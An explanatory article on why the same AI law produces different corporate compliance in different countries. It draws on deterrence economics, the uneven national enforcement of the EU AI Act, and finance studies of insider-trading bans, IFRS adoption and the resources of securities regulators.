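# Why identical AI rules get different compliance across jurisdictions

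## What counts as the same rule, and as compliance with it?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing legal duties on the companies that build, sell or use it, such as assessing a system's risks, keeping records and making sure a person can overrule it. Most of the precautions AI developers take are still voluntary, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into legal requirements. According to Sharma, Koysev and colleagues (2026) in *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases*, the European Union (EU) relies mainly on checks before a product reaches the market, China combines registration with administrative control, and the United States mostly acts afterwards, under laws for particular sectors.

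A company sometimes rebuilds its product for one country and changes nothing in another that imposes the same duty, which is harder to explain than a difference in style. A rule is hollow if it is in force but does not change what most of the firms under it do, and the same rule can be hollow in one country and effective in another. Explaining this takes some care, because people use "the same rule" loosely and "the company complies" even more loosely.

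### The same rule

Rules are most clearly the same when a single text binds several states. The treaty that sets out the EU's powers (European Union, 2012) distinguishes a regulation, which binds in full and applies directly in every member state, from a directive, which sets a result and leaves each state to choose the form and methods. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and its AI Act are both regulations, so companies in Lisbon and Tallinn are subject to the same articles.

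Penalties and enforcement under the EU AI Act can vary between member states. Article 99, in *Chapter XII*, caps the fine for breaching most duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Within that cap, each state writes its own penalty rules, decides how far its public bodies can be fined, and may let courts or other bodies impose fines. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), national market surveillance authorities, which check products once they are on sale, generally enforce the duties on high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The AI Office cannot use coercive measures on a state's territory without national authorities, and 14 of the 27 states had named no authority by the relevant deadline, according to *From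 Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they included a warning against "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" in its recitals, as the Council of the EU's text shows.

A legislature can also copy another's law or follow it closely. Albania's parliament passed a data protection law in December 2024 and said that it aligned with the GDPR, according to the think tank CEPA. The privacy-law scholar Graham Greenleaf told MLex, for *The GDPR at five*, that up to 67 countries outside Europe show significant GDPR influence. Some borrow only parts of the regulation, as several US states did when they adopted concepts such as "data controller" without a national law behind them. CEPA attributes the borrowing to shared concerns about privacy and a wish to keep data flowing with Europe. The second motive arguably gives a government a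 reason to adopt the text whether or not it has much interest in enforcing it.

Countries can also share a rule through an international standard. Each country writes the standard into its own statutes in its own words, but the duty is meant to be the same. The best-developed example comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing.

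How much a comparison can prove depends on which kind of shared rule it uses. If firms behave differently in France and Poland under the AI Act, the wording of their duties cannot be the reason. If they behave differently in Albania and Austria, researchers first have to check that Albania's version did not change any important wording. When the shared rule is an international standard, differences between national laws may fully explain the differences in behavior.

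### Law, enforcement, compliance and effect

The law is what the text requires, and researchers measure it by reading the text. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores national policies partly on whether they provide for monitoring and appropriate penalties, and whether they give a dedicated oversight body a clear mandate and legal independence. A high score on these criteria reflects what a policy promises on paper, not whether it is carried out.

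Enforcement is what authorities do when they inspect, issue orders, fine, sue or block. The usual measure is a count of cases and fines. *The Seven Year Itch*, from the US privacy advocacy group EPIC, counted at least 2,632 GDPR violations and about €6.2 billion in fines between May 2018 and May 2025. The AI Act will produce similar figures, since each member state must report its fines and any related litigation to the Commission every year. These counts depend on verification capacity, a regulator's ability to find out whether a firm meets a duty, which requires staff, skills, legal access and tests. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of misinformation regulation around the world, concluded that formal powers alone do not indicate this capacity and proposed recording staffing, funding and caseloads instead, though its own dataset does not yet do so.

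Compliance is what a firm does to meet a duty, and outsiders rarely see it directly, so they study the evidence it leaves. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes research on web tracking, which found that the dominant strategy among firms operating across borders was to apply GDPR-grade controls in the EU and lighter ones elsewhere. Anyone who loads a page can see its tracking code, but much of what the AI Act requires, such as risk management, data governance and technical documentation, happens inside the company. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found GDPR terminology throughout AI companies' policies but only faint traces of the AI Act. Mistral, a French developer, was the only company to refer to the Act explicitly, in a supplemental document. The lack of references to the Act is weak evidence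 of non-compliance, since a firm can meet a duty without mentioning it in a privacy policy, or mention it and do nothing.

There is also no agreed standard for how firms turn each duty into a test or procedure, which takes legal, technical and domain knowledge. *MARLA* (2026) argues that if every company does this ad hoc, the assessments will be hard to compare across companies, sectors and member states. What counts as compliance can also change once a regulator publishes guidance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that, under the regulator's enforcement policy, a firm that followed the guidance often need only correct the failure for the future. In practice, a duty to achieve an outcome then becomes something like a duty of due diligence. Two regulators with the same statute but different guidance could therefore ask for different conduct, and a firm could comply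 with both.

Effect is whether the harm the law targets falls. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call it "compliance theatre" when audits pass but the harm continues. The FATF separates the law from its results more than most. Under the FATF (2013) methodology, experts from member countries assess another country on "technical compliance", meaning whether its laws match the recommendations, and separately on effectiveness, judged on 11 outcomes. Technical compliance here measures a country's laws, not what its banks do. The methodology emphasises effectiveness, and FATF (2026) announced that its new round of assessments would focus more on results.

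### The firm's decision

Why would a company obey in one country and not in another? The standard starting point is the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person offends when the expected gain beats what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere, so that offenders differ from everyone else in their costs and benefits and not in their basic motives. For a firm facing a regulatory duty, the same reasoning gives a simple test. The firm complies if

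*C* < *p* × *s* × *F* + *L*

where *C* is the cost of complying, including any revenue the firm gives up; *p* is the chance that the authority detects a breach; *s* is the chance that the authority then imposes a penalty and that it survives appeal; *F* is the size of the penalty; and *L* stands for other losses. The product *p* × *s* × *F* is the expected penalty.

Suppose a duty costs a company €4 million to meet and the fine for ignoring it is €15 million, the AI Act's cap for a larger firm with turnover up to €500 million. For now, *L* is zero.

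| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance the penalty is imposed and sticks (*s*) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Fine (*F*) | €15m | €15m |
| Expected penalty | €6m | €0.9m |
| Cost of complying (*C*) | €4m | €4m |
| Does the firm comply? | Yes | No |

The statute is the same in both columns, including the size of the fine. To change the firm's decision by raising the fine alone, country B would need a fine of about €67 million, which a 3% cap would allow only for companies with turnover above roughly €2.2 billion. Better prosecution would not be enough either. Even if every detected breach led to a fine that was upheld, the expected penalty would be only €3 million, so country B has to detect more breaches.

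Darapaneni and colleagues reach a similar view from India's data protection law. They assume a compliance cost of 10 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), a maximum fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. With those figures, complying costs less than the expected penalty once the joint probability of breach and sanction exceeds about 3%. They conclude that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. However, the figures are illustrative and use the statutory maximum fine. At least under the AI Act, authorities have to weigh gravity, intent and cooperation, and if the typical fine is well below the maximum, the probability needed would be higher than 3%.

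The formula also assumes that the firm is neutral towards risk, so that halving the chance of a fine and doubling its size changes nothing. Becker showed that this is a special case. An offender who dislikes risk responds more to a bigger punishment, and one who likes it responds more to a higher chance of conviction. The early studies Becker cites, of seven felonies in the United States, found that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, but it is far from obvious that a company with a legal department would respond the same way. Becker also noted that detection takes police, judges and juries, while a harsher sentence looks nearly free, which creates steady political pressure to spend little on catching offenders and punish severely the few who are caught. A legislature does much the same when it writes a very large fine into an AI law and gives the regulator a small budget.

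The firm's own estimate of the chance and size of a fine matters most. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a legal study from when the GDPR was still a proposal, illustrates this with a 1% chance of a €1 million fine, an expected loss of €10,000 that no large firm will notice. But the study adds that some firms break rules because they lack information, and explaining the law to them may do more than threatening them.

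The other losses, *L*, can make compliance worthwhile even where the expected penalty is tiny. In country B, an *L* above €3.1 million would be enough. The most obvious such loss is to reputation. Darapaneni and colleagues multiply reputational loss by the chance of detection and sanction, on the view that a firm's name suffers only once the breach comes out. Here *L* is not multiplied by that chance, because some losses can occur without a regulator. A hospital or a bank may refuse to buy a system without proof that it meets the rules. Customers can reward careful firms only if they can tell them from careless ones. Professional norms may matter too, if an engineer or an in-house lawyer refuses to sign off on a release even when breaking the rules would be profitable. People can also sue. Freshfields' *2026 data law trends* describes businesses that acquire claims from thousands of individuals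 and pursue them together, and the law firm rates the risk of such collective actions as low in some countries and high in others. *L* therefore also varies between countries, sometimes even under the same legal text.

### Comparing countries

Fines can be a misleading measure of how strict a country is. Suppose each country in the example above has 100 identical companies. In country A all of them comply, so the regulator fines nobody. In country B none of them complies, and with a 6% chance of a fine for each, about six receive fines totalling €90 million. A ranking by total fines would make country B look stricter.

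In other cases a high total does reflect a vigilant regulator, and the total alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* adds that the enforcement researchers can observe may cluster in places with stronger administration and better reporting, not in places with more enforcement. Sharma and colleagues concede that their enforcement data, especially for China, is second-hand.

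The totals themselves are uncertain. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) warns that authorities may have issued some fines confidentially, that firms in most jurisdictions have won appeals, and that the French figures may include fines under other laws. A single €1.2 billion decision from May 2023 also skews the totals, making up about a fifth of EPIC's seven-year figure.

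Firms also choose where to locate, and under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" that choice determines who investigates them. The data protection authority (the public body that enforces data protection law) in the country of a firm's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it, though authorities in other countries can object to its draft decisions. A country's total fines therefore depend partly on which firms have their headquarters there. According to a summary on JD Supra, the European Data Protection Board takes the view that if a company sets up its main establishment in a European country, or moves it there from outside Europe, pending cases pass to that country's authority. If firms prefer lenient authorities, the firms with most to hide will gather in lenient countries, and a simple comparison of countries will confuse differences in enforcement with differences in the firms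 themselves.

A law's age also distorts comparisons of compliance. Almost two years passed between the opening of proceedings against the social network X and the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A new law may have produced no fines simply because too little time has passed.

Countries with strict regulators also differ from the rest in other ways. They may be richer, have bigger markets and busier courts, or have changed their laws in the same year that they hired more inspectors, which is why *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* does not try to separate the effect of legal reform from that of added capacity. Darapaneni and colleagues propose ways to address this problem for India. One is to compare Indian firms before and after the law takes effect with similar firms in countries whose rules did not change. Another is to compare firms just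 above and just below the threshold for the heaviest duties. They add a caution that applies fully to AI law. The rules are arriving at the same time as the technology, so a sound comparison needs firms that adopted generative AI without coming under the rule.

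## How evenly is the EU's AI Act enforced?

The AI Act is the closest thing to an experiment that AI law has produced so far, with 27 states each setting up their own authorities to enforce the same text. The experiment is rough because governments chose how fast to move and whom to put in charge, so enforcement was not assigned at random. It is also limited in scope, since the European Commission enforces part of the Act itself and the heaviest duties that states will enforce do not apply yet.

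### Which duties the states enforce

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this division of work between the states and the Commission a hybrid. The states enforce the rules on AI systems, which are finished products and services such as a CV-sorting program, not the general-purpose models underneath them. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

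The AI Act's rules on AI systems depend on risk. The Act bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and it requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI. National notifying authorities approve and monitor the independent bodies that test and certify high-risk systems before they go on sale. After that, national market surveillance authorities take over. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, gain access to documentation, data sets and source code, ask for corrections and impose penalties. They must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

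The division of enforcement between the EU and its member states changed in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force. With some exceptions, the AI Office now has sole charge of any system that comes from the same corporate group as the model it runs on, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A comparison between states therefore largely excludes the best-known chatbots. It mostly covers companies that build on another company's model, and the employers, banks, hospitals and public offices that use AI in their work.

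### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus also changed the dates on which duties begin to apply.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models (the Commission could enforce them from August 2026); states must have named authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency: chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and deepfakes must carry labels |
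| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generators already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

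In early December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties, the duties on general-purpose models and a literacy duty softened by the Omnibus apply, but the high-risk duties do not. A firm therefore doesn't breach the Act by keeping none of the Act's technical documentation for its hiring software. Firms that already keep it are preparing for the high-risk duties or satisfying a customer.

Some firms will avoid the high-risk duties for even longer. Under the amended text, a system that reaches the market before those duties apply to it stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. A company with a nearly finished hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and change little afterwards.

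In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators justified the postponement by saying that the technical standards firms would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. Slow governments therefore contributed to a delay for all firms, including those in states that had done their part. An Italian company that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 may now doubt that the 2027 date is firm.

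Eight of the AI Act's bans took effect six months before member states had to name an authority to enforce them. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission listed the bans among the provisions whose enforcement would begin in August 2026, a year and a half after they took effect.

### Who met the deadline

Article 70 of the Act requires each state to have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, and to make one market surveillance authority the single point of contact for the public and other governments. The authorities must be independent and have adequate money, staff and technical means, and states must report to the Commission on those resources. The penalty rules that each state writes under Article 99 must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Fines have two caps, a fixed sum and a percentage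 of turnover, and the higher one applies to large companies. Since the Omnibus, the lower one applies to mid-sized companies unless the fine is for a banned practice.

All of this was due on 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that one week earlier, 21 states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. The other 14 may be less far along than this suggests, since Pinto includes Bulgaria, where the plan came from a minor party in parliament, and Germany, where it came from a draft that predated the 2025 election.

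Progress afterwards was slow. By mid-September 2025 the Commission had published contact points for seven countries, which Euronews (2025) listed as Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Six months later Marcelin counted eight out of 27, with Italy added. According to the Commission's list, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had yet to finalise their decisions. If a state misses a designation, the Commission may open infringement proceedings, the EU's formal procedure against a state that breaks EU law.

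Researchers who read the national laws themselves get a somewhat different picture from the Commission's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and runs a widely used guide to the Act, tracks designations by country. On 17 June 2026 it rated nine states "clear", meaning that both kinds of authority were in place. Twelve more had made partial progress, with a bill, an announcement or one authority, and six had appointed nobody. The Institute rated Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta clear, but they were absent from the Commission's list that spring. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on the Commission's list, but the Institute rated them only partial. Part of the gap is paperwork. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) found authorities in national law that the Commission's portals did not yet include, and attributed this to administrative lag.

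The nine clear states also include only one of the EU's five most populous members, Italy, and the other eight are small or medium-sized. A study comparing early states with late ones would therefore largely be comparing small markets with big ones.

### Two thousand authorities

In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS reports that member states had notified around 2,000 authorities to the Commission, and concludes that they had complied with their duty to do so. It also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, which have the right to see documents about AI systems.

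The figures differ because they count different bodies. EU law already regulates 38 categories of product, from toys and lifts to fertilisers, and every state has bodies, many of them regional, that check these products. The body that checks a product also checks any AI the manufacturer builds into it. CMS's examples include an occupational safety agency in northern Finland, an economic inspectorate in Madeira and the Hellenic Recycling Agency. Cabas Arráiz counted only bodies with a dedicated role under the Act and found 72, including 41 market surveillance authorities, in 30 countries (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

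Greece's recycling agency is among the 2,000, yet in June 2026 the country had still not appointed an authority to deal with hiring software or deepfakes. Most of the 2,000 will do little AI work until August 2028, when the duties on AI in regulated products begin.

A listed authority can enforce the Act only if it has power under national law to investigate and fine, staff who understand the systems, and a way to receive complaints. In the earlier formula, the chance of detection (*p*) is zero without investigators, and the chance of a penalty (*s*) is zero without penalty rules. Either makes the expected penalty zero, whatever the cap in Article 99.

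The contact point's role is closer to relaying information than to inspecting companies. *Single Point of Contact*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists its main tasks as collecting and passing on the names and email addresses of other authorities, answering the EU institutions and filing reports. A country can have a working contact point before any authority has the legal power to investigate a company.

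Naming an authority also does not guarantee its independence. The Act requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and without bias. Hungary's authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development, whose job of promoting business is in tension with that requirement.

### Five countries

Most states have assigned enforcement to existing bodies. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026), a survey of 19 countries, found that nine were using their telecoms regulators. In April 2026, only three of the 19 (Denmark, Finland and Italy) had a national AI law, and another nine had proposals. A national law matters mainly for penalties, because a government can name an authority by decree, as Hungary did, but fines usually need a firmer legal basis.

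| | Legal basis | Lead authority | Left open in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Law 132/2025, in force October 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency | Matters the law delegates to the government |
| Ireland | Statutory instrument, 2025 | 15 existing bodies; a minister as contact point | A central AI office, due by August 2026 |
| Spain | Agency founded in 2023 | AI supervision agency (AESIA) | Implementing law still a draft |
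| Germany | Government bill, February 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur | Bill still before parliament in June |
| Denmark | Law 467, in force August 2025 | Agency for Digital Government | Supervisor for the transparency duties |

Italy's law came into force on 10 October 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline. It gives the lead to the cybersecurity agency, makes the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority, and has the central bank and the securities and insurance regulators cover finance. Its full title includes "delegations to the Government", so it left some of the rules to later decrees.

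Ireland was quicker because it used a statutory instrument, which does not have to go through parliament as a bill does. In September 2025 its government said Ireland was one of the few countries that were fully ready. Yet Ireland was not among the three countries with a national AI law in Cullen International's survey seven months later. Spreading the work over 15 bodies puts each duty with people who know the sector, but a bank and a hospital could get different answers to the same question. The planned National AI Office is meant to coordinate the bodies.

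Spain worked in the opposite order from Italy, creating a specialist agency before the Act was adopted. A national law would make the agency responsible for most of the bans, many of the high-risk uses and the transparency duties, but that law was still a draft in June 2026. The agency, perhaps the most purpose-built regulator in the EU, was therefore working without the full legal basis planned for it.

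Germany's cabinet adopted its bill on 10 February 2026, but four months later both chambers still had to pass it. The bill names the Bundesnetzagentur and deliberately leaves out the federal data protection commissioner, although the German data protection authorities have published several guidance documents on how the Act and the GDPR interact, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Some other states have given their data protection authorities a role, so the same duty may go to a body with years of experience fining technology companies or to one that has mostly allocated radio spectrum.

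Denmark's Law 467 took effect on the day of the 2025 deadline and named the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the court administration. Both Cullen International and the Future of Life Institute counted Denmark as ready. After the transparency duties began to apply, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not decided who would supervise them. The previous government's bill to set up the supervision had lapsed with the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Most likely, Law 467 dealt with the duties that applied in 2025 and the lapsed bill with those that came later. If so, a single rating per country does not show that a country can be ready for one part of the Act and have no supervisor for another.

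The rules were legally binding in Denmark, but no regulator was in place to take complaints. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, insisted that the rules were not symbolic but conceded that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry objected that companies could not put off their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and needed an authority to advise them. Without a regulator, there is no threat of a fine, and firms that want to comply have to guess what the rules require.

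Staff, budgets and cases are harder to compare. The public trackers record which bodies exist and on what legal basis, but not how many inspectors each has or which companies it is investigating, so there may be cases they don't show. The resource reports that states must send the Commission under Article 70 would be the obvious source if the Commission published them in comparable form. For now, there are better figures for the Commission itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. National enforcement has begun to produce some experience to share. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, compared their experience of market surveillance and of the bans when they met on 18 November 2026.

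### What firms do differently

It is not yet known whether any of this unevenness has changed what firms do. The trackers cover what governments do, as does *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026), which maps national AI laws and bills. It concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about where trouble will come from, not a finding about companies.

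A few sources come closer to measuring differences in compliance, but none compares member states. Xinhua reports that more than 180 organisations have signed the voluntary code of practice on transparency. Signing indicates intent, and the EU-wide total cannot be used to compare Danish firms with Italian ones. The study of AI companies' privacy policies described earlier tracked changes at firms over time. The web-tracking research found a difference in conduct under one law, but it compared the EU with the rest of the world.

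Differences between member states are likely to be small for now, because the most expensive duties do not currently apply and the transparency duties are only four months old. Many firms also sell in several states. A Danish software company with customers in Italy, for example, has to take account of the Italian authority, which must inform the other states and the Commission of any measure it takes. Any gap in enforcement is probably greatest among firms that operate only in a state without a working supervisor, such as a local employer or estate agent whose chatbot does not tell users that it is one. These businesses are too small and local to attract attention from EU institutions.

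Compliance with the transparency duties would be the easiest to compare, because anyone can check it from outside the firm. An auditor could open the customer-service chatbots of a few hundred firms in Denmark and in a country with a functioning authority, and count how many disclose that they are AI. If both groups buy their chatbots from the same suppliers, however, a notice built into the product will appear in both countries regardless of what the local regulator does. Many chatbots also probably disclosed this before August 2026, so the auditor would need to know what the same firms did earlier, which web archives may not show.

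The high-risk duties offer a cleaner but slower test. Researchers have a year left to survey how employers and lenders in different member states document and test their AI before the duties apply in December 2027, and could then survey the same firms again afterwards.

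## Does the law or its enforcement change behaviour? Evidence from finance

Many countries have had similar financial rules for long enough that economists can compare conditions before and after the rules were introduced. That won't be possible for AI law for some years. Market prices are also published every day, so researchers can look for the effect of a rule without seeing inside any company. Most researchers infer companies' conduct from those prices, reasoning that investors pay more for shares when they trust companies and their managers to obey the rules. One long-running experiment tested firms directly.

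### The ban and the first prosecution

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using information the public does not have. Outside investors pay less for shares when the person on the other side of a trade may know more than they do, so companies must offer a higher return to raise money from shareholders. Economists call that return the cost of equity, and it should fall if a ban on insider trading works.

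Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, tested whether a country's cost of equity falls when it bans insider trading or when it first prosecutes someone for it. They collected both dates for all 103 countries that had stock markets at the end of 1998. By then 87 had a ban, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Before 1990, 34 had a ban and nine had prosecuted someone. The gap between the two dates could be long. The United States banned most insider trading in 1934 and first prosecuted someone in 1961, according to The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000).

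"The World Price of Insider Trading" found that a country's cost of equity did not change when it banned insider trading, but fell significantly after the first prosecution. The Economist, reporting on an early version, put the average fall at 5%. The paper estimated the cost of equity from the monthly returns of national stock indices, going back as far as 1969, after removing the part that risk explains. It also adjusted for other influences, such as exchange-rate risk and how easily investors could trade the shares. Without the adjustments, the ban itself seemed to lower the cost.

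In terms of the expected-penalty formula, a first case shows traders that the chance of a penalty is not zero. But it is a crude measure of enforcement. A country that brought one case in 1992 and none since counts as enforcing the law, while a country whose regulator deters all violations or settles out of court does not. Countries may also start prosecuting while their courts and civil service are improving in general, which could lower the cost of equity even if the insider-trading case had no effect.

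Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) took up this last problem in a sequel, *When No Law is Better than a Good Law*. They used the same data, with returns for 55 countries, but allowed the law, its enforcement and the cost of equity to influence one another. Countries were indeed more likely to pass and enforce bans when law and order or the quality of the bureaucracy improved. With this taken into account, the cost of equity still fell after enforcement.

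The wording of the laws did not predict which ones had an effect. The American rule is a general ban on fraud in share dealing and does not contain the phrase "insider trading". Pakistan's rule plainly banned anyone who had been associated with a listed company in the previous six months from trading on unpublished price-sensitive information, but Pakistan had not enforced it by the end of 1998.

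The sequel's main finding is that the cost of equity rose when an emerging market banned insider trading and did not enforce the ban. Bhattacharya and Daouk explain this with a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by breaking a rule but all do better if everyone keeps it than if everyone breaks it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two traders earn 10 each if both obey and 4 each if neither does. If only one obeys, the rule-breaker earns 13 and the other earns 1. Without a law, both trade on inside information and earn 4. With an enforced law, both earn 10. With an unenforced law, a trader who obeys out of principle or fear of disgrace earns 1, which is less than with no law. In a real market the harm extends beyond that trader, because the remaining insiders face less competition and have more reason to look for better secrets.

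They did not find this harm in developed markets, and the finding depended on how they measured respect for the law. The harm appeared when they sorted countries by corruption or by controls on foreign capital, but not when they used levels of trust, the protection of small shareholders or the share of foreign investors. They also limit the argument to conduct that protects the person who engages in it, as trading on inside information does. It does not cover pollution, because a factory that pollutes does not protect itself from its neighbours' pollution.

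A single prosecution may also achieve less where institutions are weak. *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness* covers 48 countries between 1980 and 2003. Share prices carried more information about individual companies after a country first enforced its insider trading ban, but mainly in developed markets. In emerging markets the change was insignificant, although enforcement still lowered the cost of equity.

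### Common accounting rules, with and without new inspectors

From 2005, EU companies with traded shares had to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Researchers at first credited the new rule with effects that new enforcement may have caused. The arrangement resembles the AI Act's, in that one EU regulation sets the duty and each member state is responsible for making companies comply.

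*Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) found that, in a sample of 26 countries, shares on average became more liquid, meaning easier and cheaper to trade, around the time the standards became compulsory. Liquidity is a reasonable measure because people trade more readily when they trust a company's accounts. But the gains were much weaker outside the EU, and the EU was changing many other financial rules in those years, so the standards may not explain all of the gains.

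Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, re-examined the question using 613,752 quarterly observations of firms in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. They surveyed securities regulators and accounting specialists to find out when each country had substantially changed its enforcement of reporting rules. Five countries did so when they introduced IFRS: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Norway, which is outside the EU but follows its capital-market rules. They set up new agencies, gave supervisors more money, raised penalties or began to review companies' accounts on their own initiative.

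Because companies close their books in different months, two firms in the same country could come under the new rules in different quarters. A shock to the national market would affect both at once, so researchers can separate its effect from that of the reporting rules.

Liquidity rose by 18 to 23% in the five countries that had also changed enforcement. The average firm's shareholders saved between $0.35 million and $1.5 million a year in trading costs. Christensen and colleagues found little sign of a gain in the rest of the EU or in adopting countries elsewhere.

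Countries with similarly strong institutions that adopted the standards without changing enforcement gained little or nothing, so better existing regulators probably don't explain the gains in those five countries. Australia, whose regime has historically been like Britain's, saw no significant effect.

Some companies had chosen to use the standards years before the 2005 requirement, so it barely altered their accounting. These companies gained about as much as those new to the standards, but only in the countries that had tightened enforcement. Their gains therefore most likely came from enforcement, or something that came with it.

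Another check came from countries that strengthened enforcement separately from adopting the standards. Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey did so after adoption, and Japan did so in 2005 without adopting them. A combined measure of liquidity improved by about 16% in the first three countries and 15% in Japan.

Christensen and colleagues do not claim to prove that enforcement caused all of this. Countries may have reformed auditing at the same time, the classification of which changes were substantial is partly a matter of judgment, and the study did not examine costs. It also measures the effect of changes in enforcement, not of its level. Australia's flat result therefore means only that replacing one decent set of accounting rules with another made little difference to investors, not that its regulator was useless.

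The same three economists published a 2016 study of the EU directives on market abuse and transparency. The transparency directive requires each state to have an authority that examines companies' disclosures. They found that the effects varied with how strictly states implemented the directives and with each state's earlier regulatory record. As a check in the accounting study, Christensen and colleagues counted the start of the transparency directive in a country as a change in enforcement, unless the country had already changed its enforcement. Liquidity rose strongly, but only where regulation had been good beforehand.

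A common EU law can therefore widen the gap between member states, because the states that already regulate well benefit most from it.

### Powers on paper and people in post

Counts of prosecutions and dates of reforms don't measure how much enforcement a country has. An influential 2006 study by the economist Rafael La Porta and colleagues scored securities regulators on their formal powers, such as whether they could investigate and what penalties were available. The size of a country's stock market was related to its disclosure rules but had little relation to these scores. The World Bank concluded that private monitoring and enforcement mattered more than public regulators.

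Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, suspected that the scores captured the wrong thing, because a regulator with broad powers cannot do much with them if it has no money. They measured securities regulators' staff per million inhabitants and their budgets relative to the size of the economy. Their main sample had staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34.

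Canada had nearly 39 securities regulators per million people and Spain slightly more than eight, although their economies were similar in size. France scored well above average on formal powers, but its securities regulator's budget relative to GDP was only about a third of the average. Two leading indices of formal powers were also inconsistent with each other.

The result for public enforcement reversed when it was measured by resources. Countries with more enforcement staff had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more new share issues, and the relationship was statistically significant in 19 of 20 versions of the calculation. An average country with an enforcement budget one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between countries, about $109,000 per billion dollars of GDP) would have a stock market nearly twice as large. A one-standard-deviation difference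 in disclosure rules was associated with a market less than 20% larger.

Those numbers are large enough to doubt, and part of the pattern comes from a few unusual places. Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Singapore have big financial centres and big regulators. When Jackson and Roe used a method that reduces the influence of extreme cases, staffing was statistically significant in only eight of the 20 versions. Relative to GDP, Nigeria's reported budget was four times that of the United States, which they thought might reflect a misplaced decimal point, corruption or paid posts with no work attached. Leaving Nigeria out made their results stronger.

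It is harder to tell which causes which. A country with a large stock market has many voters and companies that want the market protected, so it hires more regulators. Jackson and Roe believe that the influence runs both ways, but they had data from only one point in time for each country, so they could not check what happened after a budget rose. In *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014) could check this for the United States. They followed its securities regulator from shortly after the Second World War to 2010 and found that increases in the regulator's resources improved firms' compliance. Studying one country rules out differences between countries as an explanation, but scandals could still have both pushed up the budget and made firms more careful.

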